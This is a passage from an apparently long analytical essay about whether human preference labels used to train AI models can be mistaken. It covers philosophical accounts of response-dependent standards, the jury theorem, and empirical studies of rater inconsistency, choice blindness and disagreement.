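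"More helpful" might have meant what the original community in particular would prefer. In that case, anyone who comes later can only report those preferences more or less accurately, and the new raters' labels in favour of long answers are wrong, however sincere they are. The new raters could still improve the labels if the old raters had been tired and careless, and the new ones were good at working out what the old ones would have said when rested.

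Alternatively, the standard might refer to whichever community of raters is in place. On that reading, short answers were more helpful before the change, and long ones are more helpful after it. Both sets of labels were correct when raters gave them, so the change replaced one set with another without correcting any errors.

The choice also matters when one community changes its mind. If years of talking to chatbots taught everybody to love flattery, even in favourable conditions, flattery would become helpful by a standard that follows the current community, but no more helpful than before by one that stays with people as they were. Lewis faces a similar question about value. He denies that his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

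Both readings have drawbacks. If the original community sets the standard, a developer can't make a label correct just by hiring people who agree with it. But this gives lasting authority to whoever happened to be there first, and the 40 or so people who rated answers for InstructGPT don't seem to have done anything to earn that. A developer could make the choice somewhat less arbitrary by naming a much larger community, such as all adults now alive, and treating each group of raters as a sample from it. If the current community sets the standard, the standard can change as people do, but a later community could never correctly say that an earlier one, judging in good conditions, had got something wrong.

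Pettit offers a third option. He starts with people who rely on their own impressions but assume that they are all trying to identify the same property. When two of them disagree, they conclude that at least one is mistaken and look for something that limited one person's evidence or distorted how she took it in. Often they begin by asking other people, and the one in the minority usually gives way. Over time they learn to recognise causes of error directly, such as distance or bad light, and can then discount a response without checking how many people share it.

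Conditions are favourable when they include no factor that people have good reason to discount. Pettit says that people have good reason to discount a factor if doing so best helps them pick out the same objective property. The standard is therefore what remains after people try to resolve their differences with one another and with their own earlier judgements.

Two raters who disagree about the wool jumper could settle the matter if one points out that bleach damages wool and the other withdraws her vote for B. A rater might also disagree with her own label the next morning and realise that she had skipped the last paragraph. Neither outcome depends on which group of raters was officially in charge. If a new community of raters disagrees with the old one, the disagreement is a sign that somebody has missed something. The new raters don't automatically set a new standard, and they may be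 the ones who are wrong.

Pettit describes three things people might do when they don't settle a disagreement. They might set the case aside and agree that nobody can tell who is right. Each might go on believing that some undiscovered obstacle is misleading the others. Or they might decide that the property has no definite boundary there, as with "bald", so neither answer is correct. Both sides can always give the second response, so it is a poor way to check labels. The third would suit many close calls about helpfulness, where a developer could record a tie instead of forcing a choice.

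Pettit's account works only if people are trying to track something in common, as raters are when they want to know which answer would actually help the user. Raters who are only saying which goldfish poem they like aren't doing this, so one who likes B has no reason to suspect that her judgement is impaired just because seven others like A.

### Can a whole community misuse a word?

Every preference label applies a phrase such as "more helpful" to a new case. Pettit thinks a whole community can apply a word wrongly. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein contains an argument for a view that seems to rule this out. Philosophers attribute the view to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" because they disagree about whether Wittgenstein himself held it.

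Kripke asks what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 for someone who means addition by "plus". Her past sums don't settle it, because they also fit strange rules that match addition on every sum she has done but give a different answer to this one. Her dispositions don't seem to settle it either, because they determine what she will say rather than what she should say, and people are often disposed to make mistakes. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her determines what she means. On this view, other people say that she means addition when her answers agree often enough with theirs. As Pettit summarises it, calling her answers right just means that they are the sort most others in the community would give.

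On this view, a rater can misapply "more helpful" by departing from her community's use of it, but the community as a whole can't misapply it, because there is nobody else for it to depart from. Wright defended a similar position in a 1980 book, writing that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". Boghossian, who quotes the passage, adds that Wright no longer seems to hold the view.

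Boghossian objects that a community will make the same systematic mistakes as its members. On a dark night, he might call a cow a horse if it looked enough like one. If he can make this mistake, so can 17,000 people just like him. But if correct use is whatever the community is disposed to say, then this isn't a mistake, and "horse" means something like "horse or horsey-looking cow". Almost every word can be misapplied to lookalikes in this way, so this theory of correct use gets the meaning of almost every word wrong.

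He concedes that defenders of the view may be replacing the ordinary idea of truth instead of analyzing it. He also accepts that when people agree without colluding, this usually gives others some reason to believe them. But agreement can't be all there is to correctness. Someone who knows she is drunk wouldn't require other people's sums to match hers before accepting that they can add, because what matters to her is whether their sums are right.

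The broken web links that Anthropic's raters often favoured are a close parallel to the cow. It is far more natural to say that the links fooled the raters than that they made the answers more helpful, which would follow if the community's actual choices determined what was helpful.

In 2009, Schulz replied to Boghossian using Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the mathematics of voting. According to Dohrn's *Following Rules of Nature, not the Pedestrian Muse*, Schulz argues that a community is much more reliable than an individual under fairly common assumptions, and that an infinitely large one would be perfectly reliable. The community's dispositions would then differ from those of its members and could serve as an infallible standard for judging them.

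### The jury theorem at work

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose that each rater is right with probability p and that raters err independently. The probability that a majority of eleven is right is the sum, for every k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. If p is 0.7, the six terms are about 0.132, 0.220, 0.257, 0.200, 0.093 and 0.020. They add up to 0.922, the 92% given earlier for a majority of eleven. If p is 0.4, they add up to only 0.247. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in the table.

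| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Schulz is right that a group can differ from its members. Eleven people who are each wrong 30% of the time can form a majority that is wrong only 8% of the time. But in Boghossian's example, the cow looks like a horse to everyone, so each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding people makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

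High average accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 40% of the time on the tenth, where the worse answer contains impressive links that don't work. Their average accuracy is 85%, and putting that figure into the theorem gives 99.7% accuracy for a majority of eleven raters. The true figure is about 92.4%, and it falls towards 90% as the panel grows, because a very large majority gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

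Dohrn makes a different objection to Schulz. The majority becomes infallible only if the community is infinite, and no community of speakers is infinite. A panel of 101 raters who are each right 70% of the time will produce a wrong majority about once in 77,000 questions. That error rate would hardly matter for checking labels, but it does matter for a theory of what makes an answer correct. If the majority can be wrong even once, something other than its verdict must make it wrong.

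Dohrn asks how people's dispositions could both create a rule and sometimes fail to follow it. He suggests that, at the most basic level, part of the answer is that nature helps set the rule. A person's concept of a dog picks out a natural kind, so she makes a mistake if she applies it to a cat, even if she is disposed to call the cat a dog. This won't help much with "more helpful", which doesn't seem to name a natural kind.

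### What if no answer is right independently of responses?

The jury theorem starts with the chance that a rater is right, which assumes there is a correct label independent of the panel's vote. If the correct label is whatever this panel votes for, the majority is right by definition. A panel of one would then be as infallible as a panel of a thousand, so the theorem would be of no use.

The correct label might instead be whatever most people in a larger community would choose. If 55% of the community prefer A, a randomly chosen rater has a 55% chance of picking the correct label. The majority of a random panel of eleven will pick it 63% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 will pick it 84% of the time. The theorem still holds, but only as a result about how reliably a sample matches the community's view, and it can't show that the community is right. Defending Schulz this way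 would also bring back the problem that Boghossian's cow counts as a horse whenever most people would call it one.

The theorem is more useful if the correct label is the one people would choose under favourable conditions, after reading and checking both answers. That label doesn't depend on what they choose now. A rater's chance of being right is the chance that her present choice matches the one she would make under those conditions. If raters make independent slips 30% of the time, a majority of eleven is much more likely to be right than one rater. But if a badly designed screen misleads each of them 60% of the time, a majority of eleven will be right only 25% of the time, and the developer would do better to fix the screen than to hire more raters.

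So the theorem can apply even when responses determine what is correct, as long as they aren't the same responses the developer is counting. But it can't be used to justify why responses given in favourable conditions should set the standard.

### An action nobody would endorse

Researchers at Google DeepMind hold that if nobody would endorse an action, even in the best conditions, it is by definition not aligned with human values. This uses only half of the rule for a response-dependent concept, because it makes endorsement necessary for alignment but leaves open that an action some people would endorse could still be misaligned. The claim therefore doesn't settle the many cases in which people would remain divided.

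Moral realists, in the sense used here, think that some things are right or wrong however anyone would feel about them. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* describes a similar position about reasons for action, which it calls "normative realism". On that view, people have reasons to pursue certain ends whether or not anyone would respond favourably to those ends in any circumstances.

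A realist could accept the DeepMind claim as a definition of "human values" but deny that it settles how an AI system should act. Suppose everyone would be indifferent to the suffering of fish, even when calm and well informed. If an AI system spent a little of people's money to protect fish, nobody would endorse it, so the action wouldn't be aligned with human values. The realist could still think it was right.

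A defender might reply that people in the best conditions would surely come to care about fish. The realist can then ask what makes those conditions the best. If they include seeing every moral truth, it is trivial that people would endorse what is right, just as people who are infallible about colour trivially get colours right. If they include only things like full information and careful thought, everyone might meet them and still miss something. Some reasons might even be too complicated for any human to grasp.

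The DeepMind position has a practical argument in its favour. Developers cannot train a system on values that nobody could ever recognise, and observers could not tell an AI system that acted on such values from one that had gone wrong. A realist can agree that this is an excellent reason not to build such a system, but insist that it concerns what people can safely check and not what is right.

The dispute makes little difference to most labels about tone or style, where few realists would claim there is a hidden truth. It matters more when a label concerns harm to someone no rater represents. Even then, raters who spend thirty seconds on each pair are far from the best conditions for judging, so an answer they all reject isn't necessarily misaligned under the DeepMind definition.

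## Does a rater's answer report a stable preference?

A rater who picks goldfish poem A today might pick B tomorrow without having learned anything new. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this wavering the same as a lasting split between raters, but asking everyone twice would distinguish them. A rater who picks A seven times out of ten, independently each time, repeats her answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If instead seven raters always pick A and three always pick B, everyone repeats their answer.

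Survey researchers have known that people's answers can be unstable since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered almost at random when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI developers face the same problem. They want developers to check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before working on better ways to combine those answers.

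### From no attitude to a genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference falls between the two and carries some information, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording. In a classic experiment, people chose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings. An answer can also be a measurement artefact, for instance because the rater misread the text or misunderstood the scale.

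They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also think someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They worry more about value judgments, such as whether an answer is appropriate or politically neutral, and about choices that depend on things a model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

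### Do similar prompts deserve similar scores?

Ghafouri and colleagues measured instability in two datasets in which each person scored many items. In PRISM (2024), people score chatbot answers. In PluriHarms (2026), they score from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then paired prompts that had similar lists and the same rater. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

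| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of prompts (1 is the maximum) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median rater's inconsistency rate in PRISM, 56.4%, is oddly high at nearly three times the overall rate. It probably comes from a much wider pool of pairs reported in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold.

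A bigger problem is that the researchers matched the prompts but not the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different text, which is what developers hire raters to do. In the wider pool, the inconsistency rate is 54.0% when prompts need a similarity of only 0.6, and 54.8% when they need a similarity of 1. If raters were reacting to small changes in the prompts, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. A flat rate makes sense if the score gaps come mainly from differences between answers, though very noisy scores could also produce it.

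The best evidence from PRISM comes from 44 cases in which the same rater scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question.

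Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain its scores. They called the Kanye answer a constructed preference because a reader could see it as balanced or as evasive. The researchers acknowledge that these classifications are interpretations. They picked the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often raters score consistently. PRISM raters score replies within a conversation, so an offer to change the topic may deserve a different score after a different discussion, though this can hardly explain the scores for the greeting.

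Even a real change in a rater's scores may not change her preference label. Suppose she scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday because she has become stricter. Both scores fell by 20 points, but she still prefers the first answer.

In PluriHarms, all 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of the seven made the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. By the researchers' judgement, those raters were right to give different scores.

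The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Raters' scores within a pair differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Some of these gaps may still have good explanations. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps and doesn't include that reassurance. A careful rater could think the second request riskier. The two reactor prompts averaged about 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. Perhaps they didn't know enough about reactors to see that both requests were dangerous.

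### What happens when the least steady raters are removed?

For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of her scores on a random set of prompts of the same size

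A value near 1 means her scores vary about as much within the theme as across all her prompts. For most raters, the average value was below 1.

They then drew panels of five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. When they drew the panels only from the steadier half of raters, the verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix gives the number as 17 prompts but doesn't show how this yields 18.6%. Drawing them only from the less steady half flipped the verdict for 11 prompts. Some verdicts would probably flip after removing any half of the raters, so a comparison with a random half would help show how much steadiness matters.

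The abstract also says that filtering moves mean ratings by over 13 points. But in the analysis behind that claim, the steadier half's scores averaged 13.19 points higher than the less steady half's. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less steady one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, because less steady raters tend to see less harm. But their measure of inconsistency doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. A rater who gives 80 to every privacy prompt would have zero inconsistency for that theme. Another rater who gives 5 to a question about what a bank's chief executive studied, and 90 to a request for schoolchildren's personal details, would have high inconsistency, although she seems to be reading more carefully. Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove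 her and keep the rater who reacts only to the topic.

Some of the less steady raters may well be careless, but nobody has shown that their scores were wrong. Until someone does, changing 18.6% of verdicts in this way can't be called a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits explained little of the difference in steadiness, so developers can't use these traits to pick steady raters in advance.

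### Defending a choice one didn't make

We might expect raters with settled preferences to notice when someone misreports their choice. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same kind of swap with AI answers.

Fifty people, recruited through the website Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After four of the 20 comparisons, the next page showed only the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and they had to explain why it was better. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people didn't point out any.

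Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which answer each explanation described.

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the answer shown was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information" about Lucifer's brightness.

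This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after participants chose and left their recorded choices unchanged. Wu deliberately reversed labels in a separate test of reward models. Somebody can firmly prefer one answer and still not notice that the next page shows another, especially if she trusts the page. Many of the 69 explanations that fitted the original choice may come from people like this. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% also includes people who noticed something but didn't mention it at the time. Developers' rating screens often keep both answers in view, which would make a swap easier to spot.

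The experiment casts doubt on using written reasons to check labels. Nvidia asked its raters to justify each preference in a sentence or two, but Wu's participants wrote 42 explanations that fitted an answer they had rejected. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater had that reason when she chose, or even that she chose that answer. Asking for reasons could also change what people prefer. In a later study with faces, people who were misled about which face they had chosen tended to favour that face in later choices. Testing whether the original preferences were stable would have required showing people both answers again, which Wu leaves to future work.

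### Beliefs about the model's abilities

A rater's preference can also change because she changes her mind about the system she is helping to train. Suppose one video shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, but if she comes to think it sometimes swerves, she will prefer the long one, even though the car arrives safely in both videos.

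Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with simulated driving. One group first watched a video of a car obeying the rules and overtaking safely, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster car and one more cautious car. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and evened out the group sizes, each group had 46 participants.

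Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the result may not extend to hesitant ones.

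The researchers think the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments about its skills support this. Watching a crash may also make people nervous about speed. The study compared different people rather than the same person before and after a video, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answers.

If beliefs are responsible, their accuracy matters. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters who advised an agent crossing a grid with dangerous cliffs. When the agent made random moves half the time, labels from raters who assumed it never did so led to an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when raters assumed the correct error rate. Accurate beliefs usually helped, but when the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, labels from raters who assumed it never did so led to a better score (3.11 against 1.47).

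A rater who favours slow driving only because she wrongly thinks the car is clumsy has made a factual mistake and could correct her label once she learned the truth. This assumes the developer wants to know what this car should learn to do. If the instructions instead ask which drive went better, the car's general ability is irrelevant, and a rater who considers it has misunderstood the question.

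### Could strain change what raters prefer?

Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to judge answers differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for this. It defines a rater state shift as a lasting, systematic change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control during the work. The shift becomes a problem when a recorded preference reflects that state rather than a stable judgement of the answers.

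They use simple arithmetic to show how such an effect could survive averaging. Let f be the share of labels from strained raters, and let δ be how much strain changes the probability of preferring a particular answer. The overall probability then changes by f × δ. If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this three-point shift.

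A reward model that fits the new split exactly has a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, between the two answers. Ideal tuning with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A small shift among raters could therefore noticeably change the tuned model if it occurred across many prompts of the same kind.

Shared working conditions could also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose a vendor groups 1,000 raters into teams of 200, and the correlation between team members' answers is 0.1. The team structure then multiplies the variance by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. The 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

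All these numbers are illustrations; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters. Earlier research and journalism do document that many content moderators and safety labellers see disturbing material under heavy workloads, with little support. It is unknown whether people who compare AI answers work under similar strain, and whether that strain changes their labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters, namely that this preference grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires records that only companies hold. The other four are about models. One, for example, is that the pattern is strongest in replies to distressed users.

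The planned pilot would measure the pattern in three versions of the Tülu 3 model, using 200 prompts. It can test whether the measurements work but not the main hypothesis, because GPT-4o rather than strained humans judged the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3. A company could learn more by having the same raters judge the same pairs before and after a period of distressing work.

### Two questions about the same item

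Raters can also give different answers because they are answering different questions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same item differently when they answer a factual question about it than when they judge whether it breaks a rule based on those facts. For example, if a forum bans insults and one friend jokingly calls another an idiot, a rater might say that the comment contains an insult but doesn't break the rule.

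This rater hasn't contradicted herself, and both of her answers may express settled views. The developer makes the error by using the factual label to train a model that enforces the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on factual labels made significantly different judgements from models trained on normative ones. The choice of question could affect performance more than dataset size did.

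Raters may also interpret an abstract word like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each could give the same answers month after month, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they understand it differently from one another or from what the developer meant.

### Which answers would a rater take back?

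A rater is wrong by her own standards if she would withdraw her answer after noticing what she had missed. The person who gave 47 to an answer that only repeated the question would surely withdraw that score after rereading the answer. Someone who scored a dangerous reactor request 0 might withdraw the score after an engineer explained the request, and someone who thought the car was clumsy might change their mind after watching it drive well. In each case, a developer can say what made the conditions unfavourable without first deciding which label is right.

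Strain is harder to classify. If a rested rater rejects the answers she gave when exhausted, those answers were probably mistakes. But a rater who has just read many messages about grief might think she now understands better what a grieving user needs. She would then have a reason to trust her later answers, and the developer couldn't assume that the answers she gave when calmer were better.

The two scores for the Kanye answer needn't involve a mistake. The rater may have understood the answer both times, but thought about its balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on the other. If she considers both and settles on a score, her earlier labels can match or miss it, even though she hadn't settled on it when she gave them. If her score still depends on which thought comes to mind first, she has no settled preference for a label to match. She probably has no settled preference about the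 greeting, where she may think only that the reply is fine.

If a rater has a weak preference and would choose A over B 75% of the time, a single vote for B isn't a mistake. Only the share of her votes for A over many repetitions could match or misrepresent her preference.

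## Why do raters disagree with one another?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a pair of answers on which raters disagreed. A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer, at 356 words, includes a numbered list of things to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Such a split could have at least four causes. A rater may have made a slip, such as clicking the wrong button or not reading past the first line. The prompt doesn't say who the gift is for, so raters may have imagined different people. The instructions may not define "better", so that one rater takes it to mean more thorough and another takes it to mean quicker to read. Or raters may understand the prompt and the criterion in the same way but have different values or expertise. For example, a jeweller might spot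 a false claim about silver that everyone else misses.

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of the remedies in the table.

| Source of disagreement | What would reduce it | What a rater probably does if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Shorter sessions, breaks, checks for rushed answers | Often changes her answer |
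| Unclear items | Adding the missing details, or trying prompts out on a few raters first | Wavers, or fills the gap in the same way each time |
| Open criterion | Instructions that define "better", with worked examples | Repeats her answer |
| Different values or expertise | For expertise, recruiting people who know the subject or letting raters share facts. For values, discussion may help a little | Repeats her answer |

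A developer could remove disagreements over values by hiring only raters who share the same values. But unless she could show that the excluded raters were mistaken, she would be replacing their judgments rather than correcting them.

### Two groups with the same vote

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. The raters might all prefer A but carelessly choose B 40% of the time, which would make all 40 votes for B mistakes. Or 60 of them might always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, in which case the votes for B need not be mistakes.

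A developer can't tell from the vote which group she has. Inter-rater agreement doesn't help either, because two raters drawn at random agree about 52% of the time in either group (0.6² + 0.4²). She can tell the groups apart by asking the same raters twice, as long as their slips on the two occasions are independent.

| | Careless group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A both times | 36 | 60 |
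| Change their answer | 48 | 0 |
| Choose B both times | 16 | 40 |
| Self-agreement | 52% | 100% |

Real groups are often somewhere in between. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, 30% prefer B, and everyone slips a quarter of the time. The share of votes for A is again 60% (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but self-agreement is now 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). A developer who sees a 60/40 vote and 62.5% self-agreement can also work backwards. If she assumes that everyone slips equally often and less than half the time, the slip rate must be 25% and the underlying split must be 70 to 30.

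When raters label the same items twice, the second round has to come late enough that they don't just remember their first answers, or self-agreement will look too high. Repeating items also catches only mistakes that vary. A rater who is fooled by a broken web link will probably be fooled by it next month too, and one who has misread the instructions will go on misreading them. High self-agreement therefore rules out random slips as the main cause of disagreement between raters, but it doesn't show that they hold different values. To test that, a developer would have to add the missing details to the prompt, define the criterion, point out the relevant facts, and then see who still disagrees.

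### What divides raters in preference data?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters each. HelpSteer2, an earlier member of the Nvidia series, has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater either called it a tie or expressed only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

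Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The last figure is much higher probably in large part because Nvidia had filtered out disagreement from HelpSteer3-Preference, whereas Zhang and colleagues put back the pairs that had divided raters and that Nvidia had removed from HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement could have several causes.

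| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
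| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from ambiguous items. One prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. A user might have wanted either. Disagreements about length and format look more like the result of a criterion left open, since a sentence in the instructions could say whether raters should favour the shorter of two complete answers. Differences in values seem most likely to matter for refusals. Refusals are much more common in MultiPref, some of whose prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

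Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites them as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure rater error. Zhang and colleagues' coding can't support that figure. Its category for mistakes covers errors in the chatbots' answers, such as invented facts, which raters may miss or weigh differently. It has no category for a rater's own slip, because a slip leaves no trace in the text. If someone meant to choose the short necklace answer and clicked on the long one, a researcher reading the pair afterwards would attribute the disagreement to length.

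The researchers also had to guess at raters' reasons for disagreeing. To check the method, three of them independently coded 100 new pairs. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

Zhang and colleagues also give better evidence that the disagreement isn't random. If raters were equally likely to slip on every pair, nobody could predict from the text alone which pairs would split them. The researchers trained reward models to predict how widely raters' verdicts would spread. Given one sharply divided pair and one that raters agreed on, the best model for each dataset identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time in MultiPref and 64.8% in HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority verdicts scored 45.8% and 48.2% when the researchers treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement.

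Something about the answers themselves makes raters disagree. But predictable disagreement can still be partly due to error, because raters may make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when the answers are long and nearly equal in quality.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

If most disagreement comes from carelessness or lack of knowledge, experts should agree much more than ordinary raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a written rubric that described each point on each scale. The answers replied to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, addiction and psychosis, and GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 each. The psychiatrists practised together for 90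 minutes, then scored the answers alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. Values under 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. The overall value was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or chance.

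In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first looked at whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. C stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about its user.

The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A averaged 3.82 and B averaged 3.54. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4. C told the interviewers that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

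Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that practice and discussion wouldn't settle unless someone gave up a clinical philosophy. They are surely right that C didn't give 332 answers the same score by accident, but the rubric also left the criterion partly open to interpretation. It gives a 2 to an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 to one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that simply suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. One more sentence in the rubric could have specified its score. The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about whether that rule was good psychiatry, but they could have applied it in the same way.

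Some of the disagreement also came from unclear items. B pointed out that the same answer might suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters might picture different patients. Telling the psychiatrists the user's age, history and access to care would reduce this disagreement, although a chatbot often doesn't know them either.

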